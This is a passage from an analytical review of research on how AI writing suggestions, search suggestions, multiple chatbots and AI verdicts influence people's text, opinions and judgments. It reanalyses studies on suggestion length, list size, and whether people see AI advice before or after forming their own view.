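Both influence scores are differences from essays written without AI, so their statistical significance means only that people reported more influence from an AI when they had one. The regression implies an average rating of almost exactly zero for the essays without AI. The scale is supposed to start at 1, so the researchers probably entered zeros for those essays. If so, 5.07 and 5.91 are roughly the average ratings for the essays written with AI, and both are in the bottom third of the scale.

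The comparison that matters is between sentences and paragraphs, and the paper does not report a test of it. The difference is 0.84 points. Its standard error depends on *r*, the correlation between the two estimates:

standard error = √(0.46² + 0.49² − 2*r* × 0.46 × 0.49)

If *r* is zero, the standard error is 0.67 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, which includes zero. But the same people gave both ratings, so the estimates are probably correlated. The difference would be statistically significant if *r* were at least about 0.6. The published figures do not include *r*, so they don't show whether the difference is significant.

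Even a significant difference would only be a difference in self-reported influence. The survey asked whether the AI's text had influenced people's opinion on the topic, but the analysis describes the same measure as influence on their response. Someone who inserts a 110-word paragraph about college athletes might report a lot of influence because the AI wrote so much of the essay, even if their opinion stayed the same. Others might not notice that their opinion had shifted, as happened to many people in the experiments with opinionated assistants.

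The researchers had no independent way to check these ratings. They did not give GPT-3 a side to argue, so they could not measure whether people moved towards it. Also, 78 of the 131 participants rated the paragraphs straight after using sentences, which could have encouraged them to compare the two.

### Answering letters to a legislator

In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 Americans with an interest in politics to act as staff in a legislator's office. Each answered three letters taken from real open letters on subjects such as health insurance and climate change. Forty people wrote unaided, 40 could ask an AI to suggest sentences, and 40 could ask it for a complete draft.

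To get a sentence, participants typed "@" and chose from five suggestions of up to 20 tokens each. They could first highlight a sentence in the letter to get suggestions that responded to it. To get a draft, they clicked a button, and a full reply appeared in the editor.

| Average | No AI | Sentences | Full draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for three replies | 16.4 min | 15.8 min | 8.5 min |
| Share of text from suggestions | None | 51% | 76% |
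| Words per reply | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Readers' rating of helpfulness (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Drafts roughly halved the time people needed, while sentence suggestions saved no detectable time. People with sentence suggestions spent nearly four minutes choosing between them, which offset most of the time they saved elsewhere. They were also less satisfied with the help, but felt more strongly that they had written the emails themselves.

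People removed the draft completely in only two of 120 replies and sent it unchanged in 31. People given sentence suggestions asked for help an average of 6.6 times per reply and accepted a suggestion about half the time. They accepted 61% of the suggested replies to a highlighted point, but only 37% of the suggestions that continued their own text. A staff member who highlights "my insulin costs too much" has already chosen what to answer, whereas a continuation may say something they didn't intend.

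The drafts averaged 74 words and the finished replies 88. If about 76% of those 88 words came from the draft, people kept roughly nine tenths of the draft and added about 21 words of their own. Fu and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the draft's length. That can't be the whole explanation, because people who got sentence suggestions never saw a draft, yet their replies were almost as short.

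Although the replies written with drafts contained so much AI text, a separate group of 1,000 people rated them as more helpful than replies that people had written alone. The group also rated the replies written with drafts higher than unedited drafts (0.69 compared with 0.62), so even light editing may have been useful.

The sentences and drafts differed in more than length. People could choose from five sentences but saw only one draft at a time. GPT-3 had the whole letter when it wrote a draft but less context when it suggested a sentence, and the 20-token limit cut some sentences short. Unlike the sentences, the draft was a default, because it went straight into the reply. Part of the 25-point gap in AI text may therefore come from people leaving the default in place or from the drafts being better suggestions.

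Fu and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and their participants were writing on behalf of someone else. Both groups with AI were neutral about whether it had suggested arguments they had not thought of. The experiment therefore provides good evidence about speed and where the text came from, but little about persuasion.

### Why length could work in either direction

A longer suggestion can shape more of a reply's framing, and its structure is harder to change. Suppose a constituent complains about both the price of insulin and long waits to see a doctor. A full draft may deal mainly with the price, promise to "explore solutions" and mention the waits in a subordinate clause. A staff member can easily delete the promise, but giving the two complaints equal weight means planning the reply again. Fu and colleagues found that people given full drafts mostly went straight to editing without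 planning, while people given sentence suggestions still had to decide what to cover.

Shorter suggestions leave more of the plan to the writer, but they can interrupt more often. Participants who received sentence suggestions requested them 6.6 times per reply and saw about 33, because each request produced five. At 20 tokens each, that could be as much as 500 words, compared with 74 in an average draft. Some suggestions were repetitive, and people may not have read them all, but they may still have read several times as much AI text as those who received drafts. If reading one-sided arguments is enough to influence people, the total amount of text could matter more than the length of each suggestion.

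Longer suggestions could also put more of an AI's framing into a text while changing the writer's own opinion less. People infer their opinions partly from what they have written, a process called self-perception, and this should work less well if they do not feel that they wrote it. Someone who sends a complete AI draft may think of its arguments as the computer's, whereas someone who builds an essay from a dozen accepted sentences has agreed to each one and supplied the connections between them. The idea is plausible because writers felt less ownership with paragraph suggestions than with sentences, but neither experiment tested it.

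To test whether showing an argument one sentence at a time makes it more or less persuasive, researchers could have a model write a 100-word argument for one side of an issue. One group would see it all at once and another would see it sentence by sentence, in the same place and without alternatives, so both groups could read the same words. The researchers would ask participants for their opinions weeks before and again afterwards, and compare how much each group's opinions changed.

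### Longer suggestions from newer models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on length, but none described here varied length alone. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It used Llama 3 8B, a small 2024 model, and had 126 people answer nine emails each on their own phones. They wrote three replies without AI and three with a tool that generated a full reply. For the other three, they could tap sentences in the incoming email to get suggested responses, and could then have the AI improve the whole message.

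As in Fu and colleagues' experiment, full replies saved the most time. Participants took an average of 2.0 minutes with them, compared with 3.0 with the sentence-based tool and 3.2 by hand. Preferences were more evenly divided, with 49% choosing full replies and 44% the sentence-based tool.

People sent 78% of the full replies unedited and left 92% of accepted sentences unedited. A full reply contains several sentences that might each need a change, so the higher figure for sentences does not mean that people checked them less. If people edited 8% of sentences independently, they would change something in about a third of five-sentence emails (1 − 0.92⁵ = 0.34), but they edited 22% of the full replies. This rough comparison fits the idea that people edit each part of a long suggestion less, though the difference is modest.

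Longer suggestions also made different people's replies more alike. On a scale where higher numbers mean greater similarity in meaning, replies to the same email averaged 0.58 when written by hand, 0.68 with the sentence-based tool without the final improvement, and 0.76 with full replies. Participants chose whether to use the improvement, so the 0.68 may partly reflect which people and emails it covers.

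The study also tested whether people let AI text replace what they needed to say, by giving participants facts that the model did not have, such as a date when they could not attend a school reunion. A key point was missing from 13% of the replies written by hand, 18% of those written with the full-reply tool and 23% of those written with the sentence-based tool, which made shorter suggestions. But when people had either tool write a full reply without giving it any information, 49% of the 83 emails missed a key point. Whether the writer contributed anything beforehand seems to have mattered more than the length of the suggestion.

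*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in political writing. In the study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, and for each one listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the list or the participant's paragraph. Participants could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. They preferred the AI's version to their own paragraph in 63% of cases.

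Readers who did not know which version they were seeing rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. Across 20 such ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the model was given only the writer's numerical rating and 10.2 when it was given the list of reasons. The change fell to 6.0 when the model was given the full paragraph and told to improve it, and to 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. The AI produced a paragraph in every case, so this difference probably has more to do with how much the writer supplied than with the suggestion's length. These ratings measure how readers saw the writers, and the study does not show that the writers' own opinions became more extreme.

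Whole texts from an AI can also make a position look weaker. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, participants who had GPT-4o mini write much of their essay about money and happiness took a neutral position 69% more often than people without AI. Light users' essays resembled the unaided ones. Part of this difference may come from who chose to rely on the model. The instructions may also explain the contrast with the political paragraphs. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position, while someone who simply asks for an essay may get both sides.

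Writers feel less ownership of their text even when suggestions are short. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) limited suggestions to one sentence of at most 30 tokens and showed them only on request. Their 176 participants rated their ownership 0.85 to 1.0 points lower on a seven-point scale than when they wrote without AI. That is 14–17% of the scale's range, similar to the 19% drop with sentence suggestions in the 2024 experiment and well below the 30% drop with paragraphs. But participants wrote an email without AI, and a proposal and a cover letter with it, so the type of document could explain some of the drop.

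Zhang and colleagues recommend short suggestions to preserve authorship, although they did not test longer ones. When they based the suggestions on a sample of each participant's earlier writing, participants' sense of ownership rose by about 0.43 points, even though the AI's share of the text also rose by about five percentage points.

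## One suggestion, several, or a list

Dhillon and colleagues offered five suggestions at a time regardless of length, so their experiment can't show whether the number matters. A writer who can choose among several suggestions might be less influenced by any one of them. But a longer list is more likely to contain something the writer will accept. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on how much the suggestions differ.

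### How often at least one suggestion fits

Suppose each suggestion has a probability *p* of fitting what the writer wants to say, and that whether one fits has no bearing on whether the others do. The chance that at least one of *n* suggestions fits is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.2, this gives 0.20 for one suggestion, 0.49 for three and 0.74 for six.

A language model generates all its suggestions from the same unfinished sentence, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If a recruiter wants to cancel an interview but the model predicts a confirmation, it may suggest six polite ways to confirm.

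Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model guesses the writer's intention correctly at one pause in four. When it does, each suggestion has an 80% chance of fitting, and when it doesn't, none fits. A single suggestion still fits 20% of the time overall, but adding more can't raise the chance that at least one fits above 25%.

| Suggestions shown | Chance that one fits, if independent | Chance that one fits, if all depend on the same guess |
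|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Real systems presumably fall between these two columns. Beam search, which Smart Compose uses, moves them closer to the right-hand column because it keeps the most probable phrases, which often differ by only a word.

### Emails with none, one, three or six suggestions

In their main experiment, Buschek and colleagues varied only the number of suggestions. Each of 156 people, about 40% of them native English speakers, wrote four short emails, such as wishing a manager a happy birthday or confirming a job interview. They saw no suggestions for one email and one, three or six at a time for the others, in a list at the cursor. The researchers rotated the order and which email went with which number of suggestions. The suggestions were up to four words long and came from a version of GPT-2 trained further on about 236,000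 emails from the energy company Enron.

| Average | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which people accepted a suggestion | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted suggestions that people then edited | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Suggested words per email | – | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| Time to choose a suggestion | – | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Time per email | 196 s | 188 s | 209 s | 247 s |

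If each suggestion had the same independent chance of being accepted, an acceptance rate of 10% with one suggestion would imply 27% with three and 47% with six. The actual rates were far lower, probably partly because the suggestions overlapped. The list also ran from the most to the least likely phrase, so each added suggestion was a weaker guess, and people may not have read to the end. In lists of six, they chose the first suggestion 5.8% of the time and the last 1.6%.

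The top suggestion became less influential as the list grew. People accepted a lone suggestion about 10% of the time, but the first of three only 7.3% of the time. Some of those who picked a lower suggestion would presumably have accepted the top one if it had been alone. Others would have typed their own words, which is why acceptance rose overall. AI text made up about a third of the average email with one suggestion, 45% with three and 42% with six. People also edited accepted phrases less often when they had more to choose from, so more of the model's wording went in unchanged. This may be because they found better matches.

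Showing people six suggestions added about 50 seconds to the time they took to write an email, compared with showing none. The differences with one or three suggestions were small enough to be due to chance. Buschek and colleagues estimate that each extra suggestion added 0.6 seconds to the time people took to choose, counting only the lists from which they accepted something. Even with six suggestions, people dismissed about four lists in five, and without eye tracking there is no way to tell how many of those they read first.

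Longer lists raised acceptance more among non-native speakers. For native speakers, the odds of accepting a suggestion were about 1.5 times as high with three suggestions as with one, and no higher with six. For non-native speakers, the regression implies that the odds doubled with three and nearly tripled with six. They may have recognised natural phrases that they would have struggled to produce, or they may have found it harder to see what was wrong with a phrase. The second explanation would be more worrying, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

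Suggestions also changed which stock phrases people used. Phrases from "let me know if you have any questions" were three to ten times as common in interview emails written with suggestions. In birthday emails, phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common without them. Some content changed too. The interview email was supposed to follow a phone call with the candidate, and phrases that mentioned the call, such as "we just spoke on", were 10 to 12 times as common without suggestions. These are the most striking examples from a ranking, so they exaggerate the typical change. Because the researchers pooled the three list lengths, the comparison also can't show whether six suggestions standardised the emails more than one did.

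Buschek and colleagues looked for patterns in how people worked by fitting a hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a sequence of visible actions. These actions were typing, deleting, pressing arrow keys, dismissing a list and accepting a suggestion. The researchers interpreted the states as nine patterns, including focused typing, occasional acceptance and accepting several suggestions in a row. Focused typing accounted for about 80% of keyboard actions when there were no suggestions and about 50% when there were. Part of that drop occurs because typing past a list counts as dismissing it, whether or not the writer looked at it. People also changed patterns as they wrote, so dividing them into those who rely on suggestions and those who don't would be misleading.

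The number of suggestions shown had no detectable effect on how much participants felt like the author, although those who accepted more suggestions tended to feel less like the author. Most participants (62%) thought three suggestions were "just right". The experiment did not vary the slant of the suggestions or measure attitudes, so its results apply to the text participants wrote and not to their opinions.

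### A list compared with text that keeps coming

People can feel more like the author of a text when they pick phrases from a list, even if they type much less. In *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation*, 18 people used their own phones to write a birthday email and a story about a holiday in each of three ways: with an ordinary keyboard, with a list of three phrases of up to twelve words, and with text that GPT-2 kept adding at about a word per second.

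| Average per text | Keyboard only | List of three | Continuous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 260 | 340 | 338 |
| Key presses | 325 | 171 | 341 |
| Backspaces | 46 | 40 | 188 |
| Time, excluding waits for the AI | 146 s | 189 s | 212 s |
| Feeling of being the author (median, 1–5) | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Both kinds of AI help made the texts about 30% longer. Buschek and colleagues found no reliable increase in length with suggested phrases of up to four words, and in Arnold's 2020 experiment, single-word suggestions made photo captions shorter. Longer suggestions may therefore explain the extra text, since they can add more than the writer meant to say, but the three experiments also used different tasks.

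With the continuous text, people pressed twice as many keys as with the list and still felt less like the author. Many of those keystrokes deleted the AI's text, in runs of about 13 characters. With the list, a suggestion entered the text only when they chose it. Yet people gave both versions a median rating of 4 out of 5 for influence on wording, compared with a neutral 3 for the ordinary keyboard. A list may protect people's sense of authorship more than it protects their wording. The sample is small, and the two AI versions differed in more than the number of options, so this remains a hypothesis to test.

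Participants generally preferred the list to the continuous text, but most preferred the ordinary keyboard to either. Half of them wanted more than three suggestions, and one wanted the suggestions to differ more from each other.

### Search suggestions and one negative option

Search engines show lists of suggested queries as people type, and the suggestions can differ in slant. The psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues studied such lists in five experiments, described in *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (2023). In the fourth, 302 people saw lists of two, four and eight suggestions and clicked a suggestion or typed their own search term. Each list contained one strongly negative word, either "racism" or "execution", among neutral and positive ones.

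| | Two suggestions | Four | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who clicked the negative one | 51% | 39% | 23% |
| People who clicked any suggestion | 70% | 75% | 84% |
| Clicks for each suggestion if all were equally attractive | 35% | 19% | 11% |

The third row follows from the second by division. With four times as many options, the negative suggestion's share of clicks fell by just over half, less than the three-quarters drop that would have matched the list's growth. People notice negative information more readily than positive, so the negative suggestion kept an advantage in lists of every length.

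Epstein and colleagues conclude that four suggestions, the number Google showed on computers from 2010 to 2017, would give a search company the most control. They argue that a shorter list leads more people to type their own term, while a longer one distracts from the negative suggestion. But their percentages in the first row, which already allow for people who typed their own term, are highest for two suggestions.

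The fifth experiment measured the voting preferences of 340 Americans who knew little about the candidates in Australia's 2010 election. They read a paragraph about each candidate and said whom they would vote for. Most then saw four search suggestions about one candidate and had to click one of them. Positive suggestions led to search results that listed pages favouring that candidate first, and negative suggestions led to results that listed pages favouring the rival first. After reading for up to 15 minutes, participants chose a candidate again.

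The number of people supporting the candidate rose by 48.9% when all four suggestions were positive and fell by 40.5% when all four were negative. With three positive suggestions and one negative, it fell by 7.5%, which was not statistically significant. The negative suggestion attracted 45% of the clicks. If it had attracted only a quarter, the other two results imply that support would have risen by about 27%. Epstein, Mohr and Martinez (2018), in a white paper also titled *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)*, reported a similar pattern from 661 people, with a change of 1.8% for the mixed list. The dates suggest this was a separate sample.

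The suggestions themselves may not have persuaded anyone. Another group saw no suggestions and went straight to results that favoured one candidate, and support for that candidate rose by 39.6%, close to the figure for four positive suggestions. The suggestions mattered because they determined which pages people read next. A suggested phrase in an email doesn't lead to other pages, so these percentages are weak evidence of how far inline text would shift opinions. The fifth experiment also kept every list at four items, so it shows the effect of mixing slants, while only the earlier click experiments show the effect of list length.

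### Unfamiliar candidates and a simulated search engine

The percentages in these experiments are easy to misread. Epstein and colleagues call their measure vote manipulation power, which is

(supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, used the same measure for opinions about artificial intelligence. Biased search results raised the number of people who held the favoured view from 124 to 155. That is an increase of 25%, but a net change of about 13% of the 246 people in those groups. By the same reasoning, a rise of 48.9% from an even split gives roughly 74 to 26. *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* says that manipulated suggestions could in theory turn an even split into more than 90 to 10, but it reaches that figure by adding the shifts of two groups, and no participant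 in the experiment received both treatments.

Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, criticises Epstein and a colleague's earlier study of biased search results, which used this measure. She objects that the measure combines shifts towards different candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. She also argues that the American participants neither knew nor cared about the Australian candidates, so almost any information could have moved them. When the same researchers tested Indian voters just before a real election, the shift was between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. That could still decide a close election, but it is far smaller than the figures that made the research famous.

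The researchers acknowledge part of this problem. They excluded anyone who rated their familiarity with either candidate above 3 out of 10, and they note that undecided voters who know little are easier to influence than those who know more. Epstein and Li also excluded people with strong beliefs about the topic, and say their question applies mainly to undecided people.

The simulated search engine probably also made suggestions look more influential. Participants in the voting experiment had to study a list and click an item to continue. In an ordinary search, the list appears for a fraction of a second, and people can ignore it and finish typing, or search again with different words. A better test would randomly vary the suggestions in a working search engine and measure first how often people's searches changed, then any effect on their votes.

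### More options with the same slant

Showing several suggestions with the same slant can influence a text more than showing one. If an assistant for product reviews suggested only praise, showing six phrases instead of one would raise the number that people accept from 10 to 19 per 100 lists, at the acceptance rates that Buschek and colleagues found. If three of the six were critical and people chose both kinds equally often, they would accept nine or ten of each, and the list would not push the reviews in either direction.

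Balance of this kind is hard to achieve. People chose the first of six suggestions more than three times as often as the last, so a list with its criticisms at the bottom would still favour praise. Negative phrases may also attract more attention than positive ones, as they did in the search experiments. A list can also offer balanced verdicts on only one topic. "Worth the price", "overpriced" and "reasonable for the area" give different opinions of a restaurant, but using any of them makes the review about price.

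A model that shows only its most likely phrases won't necessarily offer suggestions that differ in meaning. Buschek and colleagues' editor worked this way, and a few participants asked for suggestions that differed in meaning and not only in wording. Buschek and colleagues contrast their editor with Google's Smart Reply, which offers two or three short answers to an email and is designed to include both a positive and a negative one. Bhat and colleagues' proposal to show writers alternatives would need a similar rule. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports that people update their beliefs more when their search results are broader, which gives some reason to expect that varied suggestions would help.

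Agreement between several AI sources may increase their influence. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss social issues, such as whether to allow self-driving cars on public roads, with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots presented the same arguments in the same order, so only the number of apparent speakers changed. When the chatbots disagreed with the participant, opinions on a six-point scale moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' side with three chatbots and 0.16 points away from it with one. Five chatbots made people feel more pressure to agree than one did, but did not shift opinions further than three did.

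Each group had only about 30 people, and the advantage of three chatbots appeared on only one of the two topics. The result is still notable because the extra chatbots added no new arguments. Agreement among copies of one model is poor evidence that a claim is true, since the copies share the same training and mistakes.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, tested mixed slants by putting 127 people in group chats with three GPT-4o agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them, and least when one opposed them and two took their side. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. This fits the idea that differing slants dilute influence, but three opponents probably also gave more opposing arguments than one, so the agents' agreement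 may not be the only cause. Some participants also dismissed the agents on their side as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously.

Those agents looked like separate speakers, whereas a list of phrases comes from one assistant. People may still read agreement within such a list as confirmation. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people at a university both single GPT-4 answers and sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no significant difference in trust, though a sample this small could easily miss one. In interviews, some participants said the similarity of the ten answers made the model seem reliable.

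One of the questions shows why that inference is risky. Keira is the oldest in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. Which of them has an elder brother? The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues print begin by naming Keira. These answers came from one model repeating the same mistake, whereas that much agreement among ten people working separately would be reasonable evidence. Newer models would solve this puzzle, but repeated answers from any one model can still share an error. Still, the extra answers helped several participants notice contradictions that a single confident answer would have hidden.

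## AI verdicts shown before or after people form their own

Suggestions that appear while people write mix with their own thinking, so it is hard to tell what they would have thought alone. Influence is easier to measure when an AI gives a verdict, such as "this camera is poor" or "this X-ray shows disease". Researchers can then record people's own judgments separately and vary whether they make them before or after seeing the verdict. If the verdict works as an anchor, it should influence people more when they see it before making up their minds.

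### An AI summary before or after customer reviews

Amazon puts an AI-written summary of customers' opinions above their reviews. To test whether this position matters, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description. They rated it again after seeing either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after seeing the other, with the order set at random.

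The researchers edited Amazon's real summaries by hand to make them favourable or critical. The camera's autofocus, for example, was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews were real and came either from customers who had given four or five stars or from those who had given one or two. The summary and the reviews agreed for some products and conflicted for others.

Wang and colleagues measured how far each rating moved towards the summary's side straight after the summary appeared. For someone whose previous rating was average, their model gives

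shift = 0.387 − 0.232*V* + 0.503*F* − 0.362*VF*

where *V* is 1 for a favourable summary and −1 for a critical one, and *F* is 1 if the summary came before the reviews and 0 if it came after. A critical summary that came first therefore moved ratings by 0.387 + 0.232 + 0.503 + 0.362 = 1.484 points.

| Shift towards the summary (points) | Summary first | Summary second |
|---|---|---|
| Critical summary | 1.48 | 0.62 |
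| Favourable summary | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Critical summaries moved ratings more than twice as far when they came first. For favourable summaries, coming first added only 0.14 points. That is about 1.8 times its standard error if the two coefficients involving order are independent, so it could be due to chance. Participants' answers about whether they would buy the product followed the same pattern.

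Redundancy probably explains part of the order effect. Someone who has just read four angry reviews of a camera has little reason to lower their rating again when a summary agrees with them. But reviews that came second had the same disadvantage, and they moved ratings about as far as reviews that came first. Participants may have seen a late summary as a shorter version of what they had already read, whereas late reviews gave them evidence they could use to check the summary. No group read a human-written summary, so the effect could come from summaries in general and have little to do with AI.

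Wang and colleagues conclude that people anchor on whichever source they see first. Their measure is not ideal because it captures the change in rating immediately after each source, whereas an anchor should still affect the final rating. If a critical summary lowers a rating by 1.5 points and favourable reviews then raise it by the same amount, the summary has left no anchor. A more direct test would compare the final ratings of people who read the same conflicting summary and reviews in opposite orders.

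When participants ranked the sources by helpfulness, they put the summary above the reviews only 16% of the time, although it had moved their rating more than the reviews had in about 28% of cases. The researchers take this as a sign that people underestimate the summary's influence. That may be right, but participants ranked helpfulness, which can differ from influence. A summary can move a rating a lot because it came first and still be less helpful than a review that explains how the shutter jammed.

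### Whether high starting ratings explain the asymmetry

Critical summaries shown first moved ratings five times as far as favourable ones. Negative information may influence people more, but the rating scale could also explain some of the difference. Participants had just read a seller's description, which presumably left many with a good impression. A person who starts at 4 out of 5 can go down by three points but up by only one.

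If both kinds of summary move people by the same share of the distance available to them, a ratio of five to one requires five times as much room below the starting rating as above it. This happens at an average starting rating of about 4.3, which is possible but would be surprising for products that people had only seen described. At an average of 4, the difference in room would explain a ratio of three to one, and a stronger effect of negative information would have to account for the rest.

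The model adjusts for each person's previous rating, but it assumes that a higher previous rating has the same effect on the shift for critical and favourable summaries. A high rating leaves more room for a critical summary to lower it and less for a favourable one to raise it. Letting the effect of the previous rating differ between the two kinds of summary would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

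The results for summaries shown second are some evidence that the scale is not the whole explanation. Many participants had already read bad reviews, so a favourable summary should have had plenty of room to raise the rating, yet critical summaries still moved ratings four times as far. But critical text does not always have more influence. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the favourable and critical assistants shifted opinions of social media by similar amounts. Shopping may be a special case, because one credible report of a broken camera is a reason not to buy it, while buyers already expect praise for its pictures.

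### Practising alone or answering alone

If seeing an AI's verdict first is a problem, one possible remedy is to have people work without the AI first. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested one version of this with a simulated medical task. Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells, and decided whether the patient had a disease. For half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the rest, a majority of light cells did.

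A simulated AI labelled each sample as positive or negative. It mislabelled every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells and labelled all the others correctly. In the third experiment, 197 people classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Some started with the AI and others started without it.

| Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | First 40 samples | Next 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
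| Alone, then with the AI | 7% | 37% |
| With the AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

Practising without the AI first did not detectably protect people from its mistakes. People who had been right 93% of the time on their own began to make the AI's mistakes as soon as its labels appeared, and ended up making as many as those who had used the AI from the start. The group that started with the AI kept making its mistakes after it was removed. About 81% of all participants said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

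Individual results varied widely around the averages. Among those who practised first, the standard deviation of the later error rate was 41 percentage points, on a measure that runs only from 0 to 100. Some must have copied nearly every wrong label while others copied few or none. No real patient depended on the answers, so some participants may have stopped looking at the cells.

More importantly, these participants practised on different samples from the ones on which the AI later misled them, so they never judged a case themselves and then saw the AI's answer to it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested that arrangement. (Matute worked on both studies.) In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. One group gave a verdict before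 seeing the AI's assessment. The other confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving a verdict. The AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third.

Agudo and colleagues report that wrong AI advice made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when people saw it before judging for themselves. They also describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people picked the ingredient in a meal with the most carbohydrate. Those who answered before seeing wrong advice followed it less often than those who saw it first, though some still did.

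The two results seem to conflict, perhaps because practising a task and answering first have different effects. Knowing how to do a task does not ensure that people will do it once an AI offers to do it for them, but giving their own answer to the case at hand forces them to look at the evidence at least once. The tasks also differ, since one involves glancing at coloured cells and the other reading testimony, so testing this explanation requires an experiment that compares practice and prior answers on the same task. The second result is also limited, because people gave their judgment before the advice appeared and so the advice could not affect it. A harder test is whether they keep to that judgment afterwards.

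Warnings helped somewhat in the tissue task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, report that telling people how often the AI was wrong reduced copying more than telling them how often it was right. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who received it still made more mistakes with the AI than people working alone. In the experiments Dolan describes, warnings did not significantly reduce the effect of biased autocomplete on attitudes. One likely reason is that people can check a tissue label by looking at the colours, while writers have no comparable way to check whether a sentence about the death penalty is one-sided.

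### Radiologists who read the X-ray first

Experts seem to stick to their first answers. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 possible findings each image showed. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's assessment, and could then revise their own.

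Radiologists reported a finding that the AI had flagged as present 71% of the time if they saw the flag from the start and 65% of the time if they read the image first. With so few radiologists, chance could produce a gap of that size (one-sided *p* = 0.07). The AI flagged a finding only if its confidence was at least 60%. Comparing findings just above and just below that cutoff gives stronger evidence, because they should be fairly similar apart from the flag.

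| Findings that radiologists reported | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI confidence 55–59% (no flag) | 20% | 25% |
| AI confidence 60–65% (flag) | 48% | 40% |

The share rises by 28 points across the line among radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start, and by 15 points among those who read the image first. Those who read the image first hardly ever changed their answers afterward. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and those 70 were about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed. Most of the 15-point rise therefore probably reflects real differences between the findings on either side of the line. The 28-point rise would include the same differences, so the extra influence of seeing flags from the start is closer to 13 points than to 28. The researchers' regression, which uses all levels of confidence, gives the same figure.

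Whether this influence is harmful depends on how accurate the AI is. This one was right about 94% of all findings, compared with 91% and 90% for the two groups of radiologists, so on average they had reason to take its advice. On findings where experts rarely disagree, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start did slightly better than those who read the image first when the AI was right (96% accuracy against 94%) and slightly worse when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

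Confidence in their own reading may not be the only reason they revised so little. A provisional reading becomes a default that stands unless the radiologist reopens it, and reopening any of 33 answers takes effort just when the case seems finished. Fogliato and colleagues make a similar point about the effort of returning to completed work. Radiologists who read first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. If a hospital introduced this safeguard, its staff might stop paying attention to the AI.

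The order made little difference for findings that need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of the AI-flagged findings when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they saw them later. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that people put more effort into the diagnoses that matter most.

They also expected the extra step to take longer, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Individual speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a one-minute difference.

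### Ten seconds to decide, or ten seconds to wait

Doctors often work under time pressure, which could make them rely more on an AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The specialists did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

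The researchers modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the person's earlier estimate and the AI's. Without the countdown, the weights were 0.57 for the person's earlier estimate and 0.41 for the AI's. With the countdown, they were 0.50 and 0.48. A ten-point increase in the AI's estimate would therefore raise the predicted final estimate by 4.1 points without the countdown and 4.8 points with it.

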